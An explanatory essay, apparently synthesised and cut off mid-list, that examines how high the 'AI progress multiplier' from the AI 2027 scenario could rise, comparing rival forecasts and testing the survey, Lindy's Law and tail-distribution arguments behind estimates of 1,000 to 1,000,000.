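# How High the AI Research Speed-up Could Go: Limits of Learning, Brain Inefficiency and the Room Above the Best Humans

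## What the AI progress multiplier is and why its ceiling is disputed

The AI progress multiplier measures how much faster artificial intelligence improves when AI systems take part in AI research than when people do that research alone. A multiplier of 5 means that one week of AI-assisted work achieves as much as five weeks of unassisted work. Better AI systems are better researchers, so forecasters who expect AI companies to automate their own research also expect the multiplier to rise. It can't rise forever, and the highest level it would settle at is called its plateau. Estimates of the plateau range from the tens, through about 1,000, to 1,000,000 or more.

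The AI progress multiplier became widely known through AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its research and builds superintelligence before the end of 2027. Its writers included Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement that explains the scenario's pace, defines the multiplier as the number of weeks the leading AI company would need, without using AI to speed up its research, to match one week of its progress with AI.

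In the second company, no AI may choose, design or code experiments, but researchers may still run experiments on AI models and use models in fixed roles such as generating training data. The size of its human workforce follows the trend from before automation, because otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by firing the researchers whom AI had made redundant.

The comparison doesn't allow either company to add much computing power, or "compute", so it covers only software, which here means the algorithms, data and training methods that make AI better. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because its feedback loop is faster. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to mass-produce. Fixing compute also prevents added hardware from inflating the multiplier. A large, fast workforce of AI researchers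 would get more out of extra chips than humans would, so the multiplier would otherwise jump whenever a new data centre opened, even if the AI had not improved.

Effective compute combines hardware and software gains by multiplying computing power by how efficiently the software uses it. A training method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles effective compute without new chips. Forecasters usually count these gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000 and twelve are a factor of a trillion.

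Because the multiplier leaves out hardware, it is larger than the speed-up in AI as a whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent progress to training compute. If software progress became 250 times faster and hardware progress kept its old pace, AI overall would improve only about 125 times faster.

The multiplier also compares progress with AI to progress by unaided humans at the same moment, on the same remaining problems, so a huge multiplier does not guarantee a huge improvement. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, Lifland described an AI with a million-fold multiplier working on algorithms already close to their limits. It would make very little progress, but unaided humans at that stage would make a million times less.

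### The milestones in *AI 2027*

The forecast assigns a multiplier to each of four kinds of AI. The superhuman coder can do all the programming in AI research at the level of the company's best engineer, but 30 times faster. The company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 copies for every human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5.

That is a small number for so much labour, and the reason matters to the dispute about the ceiling. They assume code would be written about 100 times faster, but researchers also wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next, and a pure coder does little to speed up that work. It helps mostly in indirect ways, by letting the company put its compute into the most urgent project without leaving chips idle while somebody programs, redesign experiments to be smaller, and catch bugs before they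 ruin a run. They combined rough ranges for these gains with a penalty for a workforce of copies that share the same blind spots, and got 5.8. They settled on 5 and called it a guess.

The coder lacks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The superhuman AI researcher has this skill and matches the best human researcher at the whole job. It again has the 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers, and its multiplier is 25.

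The superintelligent AI researcher has a multiplier of 250 and is well beyond the best human. Its lead over the company's top researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one, measured in logarithms. Doubling a gap in logarithms squares the ratio, so if the best researcher were worth three median researchers, this AI would be worth nine of the best. The last milestone, artificial superintelligence, has a similar lead in every cognitive task and a multiplier of 2,000. The figures of 25, 250 and 2,000 rest largely on informal surveys of researchers and on extrapolation from them.

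The multiplier lets the scenario pass all four milestones between March and December 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate is that the final step, from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence, would take humans alone 95 years. In their simulation, the multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000 during that period, so the step takes about two months.

In the scenario, AI research at superintelligence goes 2,500 times faster. According to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of the scenario, a speed-up this large on the same chips could come from choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times more from each, avoiding the bugs that would otherwise waste half of them, and using 25 times less compute per experiment. Those factors multiply to 2,500, and each would be a remarkable achievement by itself. The breakdown illustrates what the speed-up would require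 but gives no evidence that the pieces are attainable.

### The argument for a plateau far above 1,000

The forecast itself stops at a multiplier of 2,000, but in the scenario the multiplier keeps rising, to 1,000,000 by 2035. At that pace, one week of research would cover what unaided humans would need about 19,000 years to do.

Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves ask why the multiplier should not level off below 10,000, or even below 1,000. They agree that there must be a plateau but are very uncertain how high it is. They did not put much effort into estimating it, because the story would go basically the same way if the multiplier stopped at 1,000. This reasoning is reasonable on its own terms, since a multiplier of 1,000 already means a thousand years of human research each year, and the scenario's decisive events have happened by then. However, it also means that they put less work into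 the most quoted figure in the debate than into their other figures.

Their best guess is nonetheless "much higher than 1000x", which they reach through a series of extrapolations starting from research taste. Their small survey of researchers at AI companies suggests that the best have about three times the taste of the median. The median researcher at such a company is well ahead of the median in the field, and most people could not do AI research at all. So the distribution seems to have a long upper tail, with no sign that the best researchers are clustered near a limit.

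Some researchers guess how far the tail of human research skill extends by analogy with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted for millennia will probably last for millennia more. On this reasoning, the best possible human researcher might be about as far above today's top researchers as those researchers are above their ordinary colleagues. A population of a thousand or a million Earths might then include someone with ten times the research taste of anyone alive, who would need a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same progress. The people making this estimate also add a further gap of unknown size, because human minds are only a small part of the range of possible minds. They call the extrapolation highly speculative and compare themselves to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore.

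The number is also inflated by the possibility that some discoveries will always be beyond unaided humans, as human science is beyond chimpanzees. For those discoveries, the multiplier would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that 1,000,000 can be read as a loose average over fields where the multiplier is 1,000, fields where it is much higher, and fields where it has no finite value. On that reading, the million is hardly a rate, and someone who expects the multiplier to plateau at 1,000 in ordinary research need not disagree with it.

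Elsewhere in the forecast they answer a more specific worry, that algorithms will already be close to fundamental limits by the time AI takes over the research. They give three reasons to expect plenty of room:

- AI may still learn less efficiently than people do when research becomes fully automated. A system could equal the best researcher after consuming far more training than any human career contains, and closing that gap would itself be software progress.
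- Human skill shows large gains near the top of its range. If the step from very good to best is still big, the next step up is probably big too.
- The human brain has known inefficiencies, so matching it would not mean reaching a natural limit.

All three are good reasons to doubt that the ceiling sits exactly at human level, but they are much weaker evidence of how high it is. The first concerns how much software can still improve, and it would hold even if no mind could judge experiments much better than the best human does. The second bears most directly on the multiplier, because choosing better experiments speeds up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that AI at the limits of intelligence could select experiments at least 1,000 times better than top humans, because they see no sharply diminishing returns at the top of the human range and no reason to think humans are near the limit.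 But a lack of evidence for a low ceiling is weaker support than evidence for a high one. Second Thoughts notes the contrary argument that messier tasks, such as forecasting and persuasion, may leave little room to improve on the best people.

### Bottlenecks, and what the rival figures measure

The main argument for a low plateau is that intelligence cannot speed up some parts of research. Its simplest form is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If some task takes 10% of the time and nothing speeds it up, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this assumes researchers must keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. An AI that coded no faster than a human but picked experiments twice as valuable would double the pace of progress, even if every task took as long as before.

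The reply works only as far as research taste can improve. In the AI Futures Project's newer model, Lifland recalled on AXRP, even unlimited coding labour would yield a multiplier of only about 15, because the supply of compute for experiments stays fixed. Better taste can keep raising the multiplier for longer because it makes experiments more valuable, so five times the taste gets five times the value from the same compute. Lifland added that taste also has a limit, so a plateau in the thousands depends on that limit being very high.

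Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that cleverness can replace experiments to anything like this extent. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that software research needs both thinking and experimental data, and that each is a poor substitute for the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, a fixed supply of one input eventually stops growth, however much of the other is available. Erdil and Barnett found no good estimate for AI research, so they borrowed a value of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they say, a feedback loop running on software alone would die out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. They describe their evidence as low in quality and do not rule out a value of 1 or more.

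Their tenfold limit describes the total amount of progress, though, while the multiplier describes its rate. Epoch AI estimates that software has recently improved three- to fourfold a year, so a tenfold gain would take about two years at the ordinary pace. A company with a multiplier of 100 could make that gain in a week and then stall. The shortage of experiments behind the limit would also hold down the multiplier, but the tenfold figure doesn't estimate where the multiplier would plateau, so it can't be compared directly with 1,000 or 1,000,000.

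In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden conclude that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster than in recent years and might be more than 10 times faster, but would not be 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift. In their model, the remaining room for software improvement limits the speed. Fitting thirty years of progress at recent rates into one year would take thirty orders of magnitude of effective compute, and they think software has only 6 to 16 left.

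| Position | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett, Epoch AI | Less than 10 times | Total gain in software efficiency before the feedback loop fizzles |
| Davidson and Houlden, Forethought | Below 30 times, unless there is a major paradigm shift | Speed of all AI progress, averaged over one year, against the recent pace |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 2,000 at superintelligence; 1,000,000 by 2035 in the scenario | Speed of software progress at one moment, against humans without AI at the same stage |

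Even the two speeds in the table are measured differently, and adjusting for this narrows the gap. Davidson and Houlden count total progress and assume that software supplied half of it, so 30 on their scale is 60 in software alone. They also average over a year, which hides short bursts. Forethought gives about a 10% chance that ten years of progress will fit into four months, a pace of 30 while it lasts. They also compare with the recent past. Software improvements get harder to find, so humans working alone at a later stage would be slower than humans are today, and the same burst of progress would score higher on Kokotajlo and Lifland's scale. These adjustments bring the more cautious forecast closer to the hundreds that *AI 2027* assigns to its superintelligent researcher, though still far below 1,000,000. By Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation, their model gives a 20% chance of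 an explosion faster than the median in the *AI 2027* forecast.

The distance to the limits of software is also the least certain input to the simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors accepted that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range used in the simulations, which would put more probability on very dramatic outcomes.

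In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* forecast with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which uses the term "AI software R&D uplift" for the multiplier and allows for growth in compute. The new model predicts a slower median path from superhuman coder to superintelligence, but gives a 38% chance of a path as fast as the *AI 2027* median.

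## What a multiplier of 1,000 or 1,000,000 would measure

The multiplier can rise because AI gets faster or because unaided humans get slower. A multiplier of a million therefore doesn't require software to improve a million times faster than it does today, though readers will probably picture that. Part of the disagreement about the plateau comes from this misunderstanding.

### When humans would never get there

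Suppose AIs discover a new training method in a week. The multiplier for that discovery is about 1,000 if unaided humans would have needed twenty years, and about a million if they would have needed twenty thousand. If humans would never have found it, the multiplier is infinite, even though the AIs took a week.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. But human programmers wrote programs that beat Carlsen, so a limit on what people can do in their heads need not limit what they can build. In AI research, the definition lets unaided researchers build and test AI systems far better than themselves, as long as those systems don't speed up the research. So there are probably fewer discoveries in AI software that humans could never make than the chess example suggests, and many more that they could make,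 but extremely slowly. The forecast allows for this, since its median for the last step to superintelligence is 95 years of unaided human work, but its 80% interval runs up to a million years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI systems that improve their successors, describes a similar infinity. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. When a system stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, even though its share of correct answers has only risen to 100%. Likewise, an infinite multiplier means that the human pace is zero, but it doesn't show how fast the AI is going.

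### Whether 1,000 and infinity average to a million

A multiplier of 1,000,000 would be a loose average over fields whose multipliers range from 1,000 to infinity. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't say how to take this average, and the result depends heavily on the method.

If every part of a project is necessary, the total time is the sum of the times for the parts. For a project with two parts, the overall multiplier M follows from 1/M = s₁/m₁ + s₂/m₂, where s is each part's share of the original human time and m is its speed-up. Suppose a project would take humans 1,000 years, and AI does half of it 1,000 times faster and the other half instantly. The first half still takes six months, so the whole project goes only 2,000 times faster.

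For a multiplier of a million, the AI would have to finish 1,000 years of work in about nine hours. With a multiplier of 1,000, it would finish only one year of that work, or 0.1%, in the same time. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take to run, as AI Futures Project points out in the scenario, so almost everything that researchers now do or wait for would have to become practically instantaneous.

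The same arithmetic appears in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast from an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The model assumes that no task can replace another and that people move to whatever AI can't yet do. If AI handles a fraction f of the tasks, human labour on each remaining task grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when AI does half the tasks, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. This factor measures only the growth in labour, and progress in the model also depends on compute.

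The average has another problem. The calculation above takes "infinitely fast" to mean that AI spends no time on work humans could have done, but Kokotajlo and Lifland mean work that humans could never do. If a project needs even one discovery of that kind, humans would never finish it, so the multiplier for the whole project is infinite however slow the other parts are. When every part is necessary, their mixture therefore gives either infinity or, unless the slow part is tiny, a figure in the thousands.

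A multiplier of a million arises more easily when the parts of research are substitutes. For example, a company might split its effort equally between two lines of research that contribute equally to better AI. If AI speeds up one 1,000 times and the other 2,000,000 times, their combined output rises about a million times. The company could raise output further by moving all its effort to the faster line.

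*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, which is a task whose amount, or the value of a little more of it, must grow without limit for output to do so. A company can test whether a slow task is a bottleneck by considering what would happen if the amount of that task stayed fixed while AI multiplied everything else. If output would keep growing and an extra hour of the task would never be worth much, the company can skip it. The task is a bottleneck if the value of that hour grows without limit, even if output is still rising.

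Some slow parts of AI research look avoidable. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data to replace much of the data that people now produce by hand. A company with plenty of AI labour could also shift towards research that needs fewer large experiments, such as theory or work on scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools). AI Futures Project's newer model leaves out this shift, which Lifland gave, when the model was published, as one reason to expect somewhat faster progress than it predicts.

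But skipping slow work may only help for a while. An AI could redesign its own scaffold in seconds, yet *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such quick loops cover a tiny part of what makes a better AI researcher. They would soon run out of improvements if slower work, such as training the underlying model, made no progress. A multiplier of a million therefore needs nearly all the slow work to be skippable and to stay that way. The averaging argument depends on this assumption but includes no evidence for it.

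### Speed and total improvement

The limit on how fast software can improve is different from the limit on how good it can get. AI Futures Project illustrates this with the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4. If human research halves that cost every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days. But if only five to ten halvings are possible, the cost would stop falling after 18 to 37 days.

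Forethought estimates that software has 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement left, which equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace, with a midpoint of 11. Software accounts for only half of that pace, so software improvements alone would take about 22 years to produce those 11 years of progress. At 1,000 times software's recent pace, this would take about 8 days, and at 1,000,000 times, it would take less than 12 minutes.

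A plateau of a million can't be a lasting speed in the ordinary sense, because a single day at a million times the recent pace would contain about 2,700 years of software progress. Forethought's 22 years of progress correspond to 11 orders of magnitude of efficiency, so 2,700 years would take more than 1,300 orders of magnitude. Nobody in the debate believes that software has close to that much room for improvement.

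However, the 8-day calculation needs a correction because it measures speed against the recent pace, whereas the multiplier measures it against unaided humans at the same stage. Kokotajlo and Lifland deliberately leave the growing difficulty of the remaining problems out of the multiplier. They account for this difficulty in a separate estimate of how long humans would need, which they then divide by the multiplier. This is why their 80% interval for the final step runs from a few days to more than a century, even though the multiplier varies only eightfold during that step.

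Human progress would slow down near the limit, and so would AI progress. If the human pace falls in proportion to the distance left and the multiplier stays at 1,000, AI would cover about 63% of the initial distance in the first 8 days and 99.9% within eight weeks. By then, software would be improving no faster than it does with human researchers today, even though the multiplier would still be 1,000.

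In December 2025, AI Futures Project acknowledged that its earlier timelines model had confused the two speeds by treating a permanent multiplier of 2 as a permanent doubling of software's growth rate. METR's model shows why that is wrong. In it, software's growth rate equals research effort times S^(−β), where S is the efficiency already achieved and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate at first, but if β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given effort can produce. If human effort would have grown steadily anyway, the company ends up with software that is twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been but improves at the old rate. Unaided humans at that stage would manage only half that rate, so the multiplier is still 2.

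The ratio has the advantage of needing no agreed scale for AI capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially when the same progress is measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Comparing how many weeks two research teams need to reach the same point avoids having to choose between such scales. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a similar reason for leaving out diminishing returns, since an adjustment for them would depend heavily on whether one took the logarithm of the chosen measure.

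### A peak or a lasting plateau

Speed could still level off for a time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* attributes this limit to the generation time, which is the time an AI system needs to produce an improved successor. Progress accelerates while this time shrinks. Once it can't shrink further, capability grows at a steady and very fast exponential rate if each successor is better by the same proportion. This is a true plateau in speed, but it ends when capability approaches its ceiling and growth tapers off. How long it lasts depends on how much room for improvement was left when it began.

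In Forethought's model, software progress never holds a steady pace. It accelerates while the returns to software research, r, are above 1, and every doubling of software lowers r by a fixed amount until r reaches zero at the limit. With the model's central values, software progress starts at 8 times its recent pace, peaks at about 9 times and then slows.

Forethought does not calculate the multiplier on Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, but its equations are enough to do so. Every doubling of software doubles the effective AI workforce, and the model converts a doubling of the workforce into about 23% more speed. Humans at the same stage face the same harder problems without getting that extra 23%. Assuming a human workforce of fixed size and a multiplier of 8 at the start, the two measures separate quickly:

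| Distance covered towards the limit | Software progress, against the recent pace | Multiplier, against unaided humans at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 times | 8 |
| One sixth | 9 times (the peak) | About 35 |
| Half | 4 times | About 780 |
| Three quarters | A quarter | About 7,600 |

In the last row, the multiplier is in the thousands while software improves more slowly than it does now. I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, because they depend on extra AI labour continuing to make up for scarce experiments as well as it did at the start. A harder bottleneck would flatten the right-hand column. But on this calculation, Forethought's cautious forecast is compatible with a multiplier far above 1,000.

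The right measure depends on the question. Forecasting when AI will reach some level requires both the multiplier and the time human researchers would need to get there. How good AI eventually becomes depends on the total room for improvement. If AI only made research ten times faster at every stage, software would reach the same ceiling in a tenth of the time.

For safety and competition, the absolute pace over a few months matters most, so even a short peak can be important. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that fast progress leaves less time for safety research and for society to respond, and widens the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. At ten times the recent pace, a rival three months behind would lack progress that recently took two and a half years.

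The multiplier measures only how much slower research would go if a company stopped using AI to do it. A government considering a ban on automated AI research would want to know that. A multiplier of 1,000,000 in 2035 would mean that such a ban would stop software progress almost completely, but by then there might be very little progress left to make.

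## Researcher surveys and the spread of human skill

Kokotajlo and Lifland get from a multiplier of 25 to one of 2,000 by estimating the best AI researchers' lead over typical ones, then assuming that AI can repeat that lead several times over. The size of the lead is one of the most important numbers in the case for a high plateau, yet hardly anyone has studied it. According to *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring the research taste of AI models, there is little earlier work on how much an improvement in taste would speed up AI research.

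Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Eight people answered, and their median answer was 6.25 times faster, higher than the 4 or so that Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering skill, the median was 3.25.

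This ratio, the median-to-top gap, compares two imaginary companies with the same computing budget, so it doesn't measure how much more work the best individual does. A real company falls between the two because it already employs its best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that raising everyone at a real company to the top level would achieve half of the full gain on a logarithmic scale, making the company 2.5 times faster (the square root of 6.25).

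### From eight answers to a multiplier of 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier in three ways.

One method was to list everything such an AI would improve and multiply the gains. They started with the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 and multiplied it by factors for catching flawed experiments early, running smaller ones and choosing better ones. Taste alone contributed a factor of 2 to 8 from the quantity of AI thinking and another 1.5 to 5 from its quality. The product was 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. They thought this was too high and gave it little weight.

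For another estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined that every researcher worked 30 times faster with the same chips, so that each hour of thought came with a thirtieth of the usual compute. They had asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because frontier research depends more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. (The formula in their footnote actually gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8.) They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best, and reduced the total because copies of one AI share its blind spots. The result was 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

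Kokotajlo and Lifland based the remaining estimate on someone else's survey, in which five current or former employees of frontier AI companies considered a future where 30 AI copies of each colleague worked 30 times as fast. Their March 2024 estimates of the speed-up in AI progress as a whole ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get the speed-up in software alone, multiplied by 2.5 again, and got 24.

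They were surprised that two methods gave such close estimates, 24 and 26, and settled on 25. But the methods are not independent, since both use a factor of 2.5 that came from the same eight friends. The estimate of 26 also includes a deduction for shared blind spots, which cut it roughly in half, while the estimate of 24 does not. The same deduction would lower the 24 to about 12.

The rejected figure of 417 also shows that estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. The five employees' separate estimates for better debugging, smaller experiments and so on multiplied to about 14, compared with the 5 they gave directly. People seem to overestimate when they guess many gains one by one, perhaps because the gains overlap. That is a fair reason to prefer 25 to 417, though both figures are guesses.

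The next steps use only the gap in taste, because engineering would no longer be scarce. The superintelligent AI researcher is two gaps ahead of the best human, which gives a factor of about 10 (3.25 squared), and multiplying that by 25 gives 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland judge that artificial superintelligence is a further 1.25 jumps of that size away, which would multiply progress by about 18. They reduce the 18 to 8 because they expect diminishing returns, which brings the total to 2,000.

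The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the number of gaps needed to reach a given plateau. The table starts from 25 and holds speed and the number of copies fixed, so all further gains come from better taste.

| Multiplier | Taste needed, against the best human | Gaps needed if each is worth 2 | Gaps needed if each is worth 3.25 | Gaps needed if each is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 times | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
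| 1,000 | 40 times | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 400 times | 8.6 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 times | 15.3 | 9.0 | 7.6 |

On the survey's figure, a multiplier of 1,000 needs an AI about three gaps above the best human, only one gap more than the superintelligent researcher. A multiplier of a million needs an AI nine gaps above the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the headroom in choosing experiments at a thousandfold or more, but a thousandfold would raise the multiplier only to 25,000. The headroom would have to be 40 times larger for better choice of experiments alone to raise the multiplier to a million.

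Small errors in the gap grow quickly over so many steps. Nine gaps of 2 would bring the multiplier to about 13,000, and nine gaps of 4 to about 6.5 million. Eight informal answers are too imprecise to estimate the gap well enough for this extrapolation. Even if the eight people were a random sample of researchers, a 93% confidence interval for the true median would stretch from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. The respondents were also friends of two forecasters who expected fast progress, so they may well have shared some of their assumptions.

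### Whether each step brings the same gain

The table also assumes that the ninth gap is worth as much as the first. AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption in its newer model, which uses research taste to project how quickly AI improves after it has taken over coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post introducing it, warns that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

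The model treats human research taste as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by a fixed factor. The model sets the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, at 3.7 times the median researcher's, which makes that factor about 1.5.

To check this, the model's developers used a second survey with 12 responses. They compared the gain per standard deviation from the median researcher to the best with the gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the best. If skill levelled off near the top, the second figure would be lower. The ratio between the two was 1.01 assuming the best researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 assuming the best of 100. So the gain looks about constant, although the developers advised treating the result with great caution.

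This is the most direct evidence that human research skill shows no sign of levelling off, but it covers researchers only up to the best in the company. At three standard deviations per gap, a multiplier of a million would require an AI about 27 standard deviations above the best human. One reader of the model did not know whether someone even nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times better, as the formula implies. The developers replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, so its curve eventually falls below the formula, and that they trust the formula mainly around the human range.

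In August 2026, AI Futures Project published new estimates of the gap. Lifland raised his median from 3.7 to 4, Kokotajlo was already at about 4, and their co-author Brendan Halstead chose 4.35. Lifland's change was prompted by a forthcoming evaluation of AI models' research taste, not by a new survey of human researchers. Over nine gaps, his revision doubles the result. The figures of 3.25, 3.7 and 4 all come from one small group of forecasters and the people they consulted, so their closeness adds little confidence.

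Researchers can recognise taste in one another's ideas to some extent. When experienced researchers scored the same pairs of AI safety proposals for Anthropic, they agreed on the better one 83% of the time. But judging which of two proposals is better is much easier than estimating how many times faster a company would advance if everyone there chose as well as its best researcher.

### Lindy's Law and the length of the known range

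Kokotajlo and Lifland apply Lindy's Law to place the best possible human researcher about as far above today's best as today's best are above their ordinary colleagues. Turning this into a number requires choosing where the known range of skill begins. They think the median researcher at a frontier company has 3 to 10 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. The best researcher would then be roughly 10 to 30 times above the worldwide median, which is two or three median-to-top gaps. Extending the range by the same ratio would raise the multiplier from 25 to between 250 and 800. If the range starts at the company's own median instead, the multiplier rises to only about 80. If it starts at the average person, who can't do AI research at all, the method fails because the ratio has no finite value.

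A multiplier of a million would need an unknown stretch three to five times as long as the known one, measured from the worldwide median. In its usual mathematical form, Lindy's Law gives a chance of 1/(1 + k) that something will last for at least another k times its current age. Taken literally, this puts the chance of enough headroom at about 17% to 25% for a multiplier of a million and about 40% to 50% for 1,000. But the formula assumes that the observer encounters the thing at a random point in its span. That may be true of a tourist who visits a pyramid in an arbitrary year, but the skill of the best living AI researcher is not a random point on the scale of possible skill, because it depends on how human brains evolved and how many people took up the subject.

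The analogy is therefore a reason to doubt that human skill ends exactly where today's best researchers are, and Kokotajlo and Lifland assert only this part of it with any confidence. The analogy is much weaker evidence about distances several times longer than the known range. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* applies the same rule more cautiously to the trend in AI coding ability. Its writers think the trend could reasonably continue for about as long as it has already lasted, but they would not confidently extend it for thirty years.

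### Searching a million Earths

Kokotajlo and Lifland also suggest that the combined population of 1,000 or a million Earths would include someone with about ten times the research taste of anyone alive. Unlike the Lindy analogy, this claim can be checked, because the shape of the distribution of research taste determines how good the best person in a larger population should be.

Suppose that research taste is lognormal, that three standard deviations multiply it by 3.7, and that all eight billion people on Earth are candidates. The best of them would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the median. The best of 1,000 Earths would be at about 7.3, with 1.5 times as much taste, and the best of a million Earths would be at about 8.2, with 2.3 times as much. A bell curve thins out so fast at this height that one more standard deviation takes roughly a thousand times more people. Finding someone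 ten times better than the best person on one Earth would take around 10²¹ Earths.

Assuming a smaller pool raises the factor a little, because the best of a small group is less extreme and a larger population can improve on it by more. If only 10,000 people on each Earth are real candidates for the best AI researcher, 1,000 Earths give a factor of 1.9 and a million give 3.2, which is still well short of ten.

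The result is very different if the tail follows a power law, where the number of people above any level of skill falls by a fixed factor whenever the level doubles. With an exponent of 3, doubling the level leaves an eighth as many people, and multiplying it by ten leaves a thousandth. A thousand Earths would contain someone ten times better than the best person on one Earth, and a million Earths would contain someone 100 times better.

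| Shape of the upper tail | Best of 1,000 Earths, against today's best | Best of 1,000,000 Earths, against today's best |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, with the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Lognormal, 3.7 times per three standard deviations | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| The same lognormal, with 10,000 candidates per Earth | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |
| Power law, with the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median | 4.3 times | 18 times |
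| Power law with an exponent of 3 | 10 times | 100 times |

Three of the five rows and the lognormal with fewer candidates are all constructed to match the surveyed gap equally well, yet their results for a million Earths range from 1.6 to 18. The gap between the median and the best researcher therefore puts almost no constraint on the tail beyond the best. Calling the distribution heavy-tailed isn't specific enough either, because the term covers both lognormal distributions and power laws.

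Kokotajlo and Lifland's tenfold figure is plausible only with something close to a power law, but elsewhere in the same forecast they assume that research ability within the company is lognormal. The 12-response survey also fits a lognormal slightly better than a power law. A power law fitted to the 3.7 gap would give larger gains towards the top and raise the ratio from 1.01 to between about 1.1 and 1.3, depending on whether one compares the gains or their logarithms. However, a dozen informal answers aren't enough to reliably distinguish 1.0 from 1.1.

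None of this limits how capable AI could become. Engineers don't have to rely on chance differences between individuals, and they can change a network's size or learning algorithm, which don't vary much within any human population. But the calculation does remove one argument for expecting an AI ten times better than the best human, so any case for one has to rest on how machines differ from people.

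### What records of scientific output add

Researchers have studied the tail of scientific output for much longer than the tail of research taste. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, counted the publications of staff in research laboratories and found that some people produced papers at least fifty times as fast as others (*On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, 1957).

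That is much more than 3.25, but it compares prolific researchers with unproductive ones instead of with the median. If the spread is symmetrical in logarithms, a fiftyfold range puts the top at only about seven times the median, close to the survey's 6.25 for taste and engineering together. The range also depends on who is left out, because the ratio between the best researcher and one who has published nothing is infinite. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, returned to Shockley's data and pointed out that more than a third of the staff had published nothing in four years, while a very small fraction had written most of the papers.

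The shape of the tail is disputed here too. According to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's blog post, Shockley found lognormal distributions for both papers and patents. Zener (1970) reported that a Pareto distribution, a type of power law, fits the tail of success very well when success is measured by income. *Leaky Pipelines*, a collection of notes on Shockley's idea, points out that people who claim to have found power laws don't always compare them carefully with lognormals, which sometimes fit better.

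Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, sort distributions of individual output into four types and link each to a different process. They associate pure power laws with self-organised criticality, in which small events can set off very large ones, and lognormals with differences that grow proportionally. They link exponential tails to differences that build up in increments, and symmetrical distributions to processes that make people more alike. So a forecaster who assumes a power law for research taste ought to have some idea of the process that would produce it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland don't propose one.

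Shockley did propose a process for papers. To publish, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
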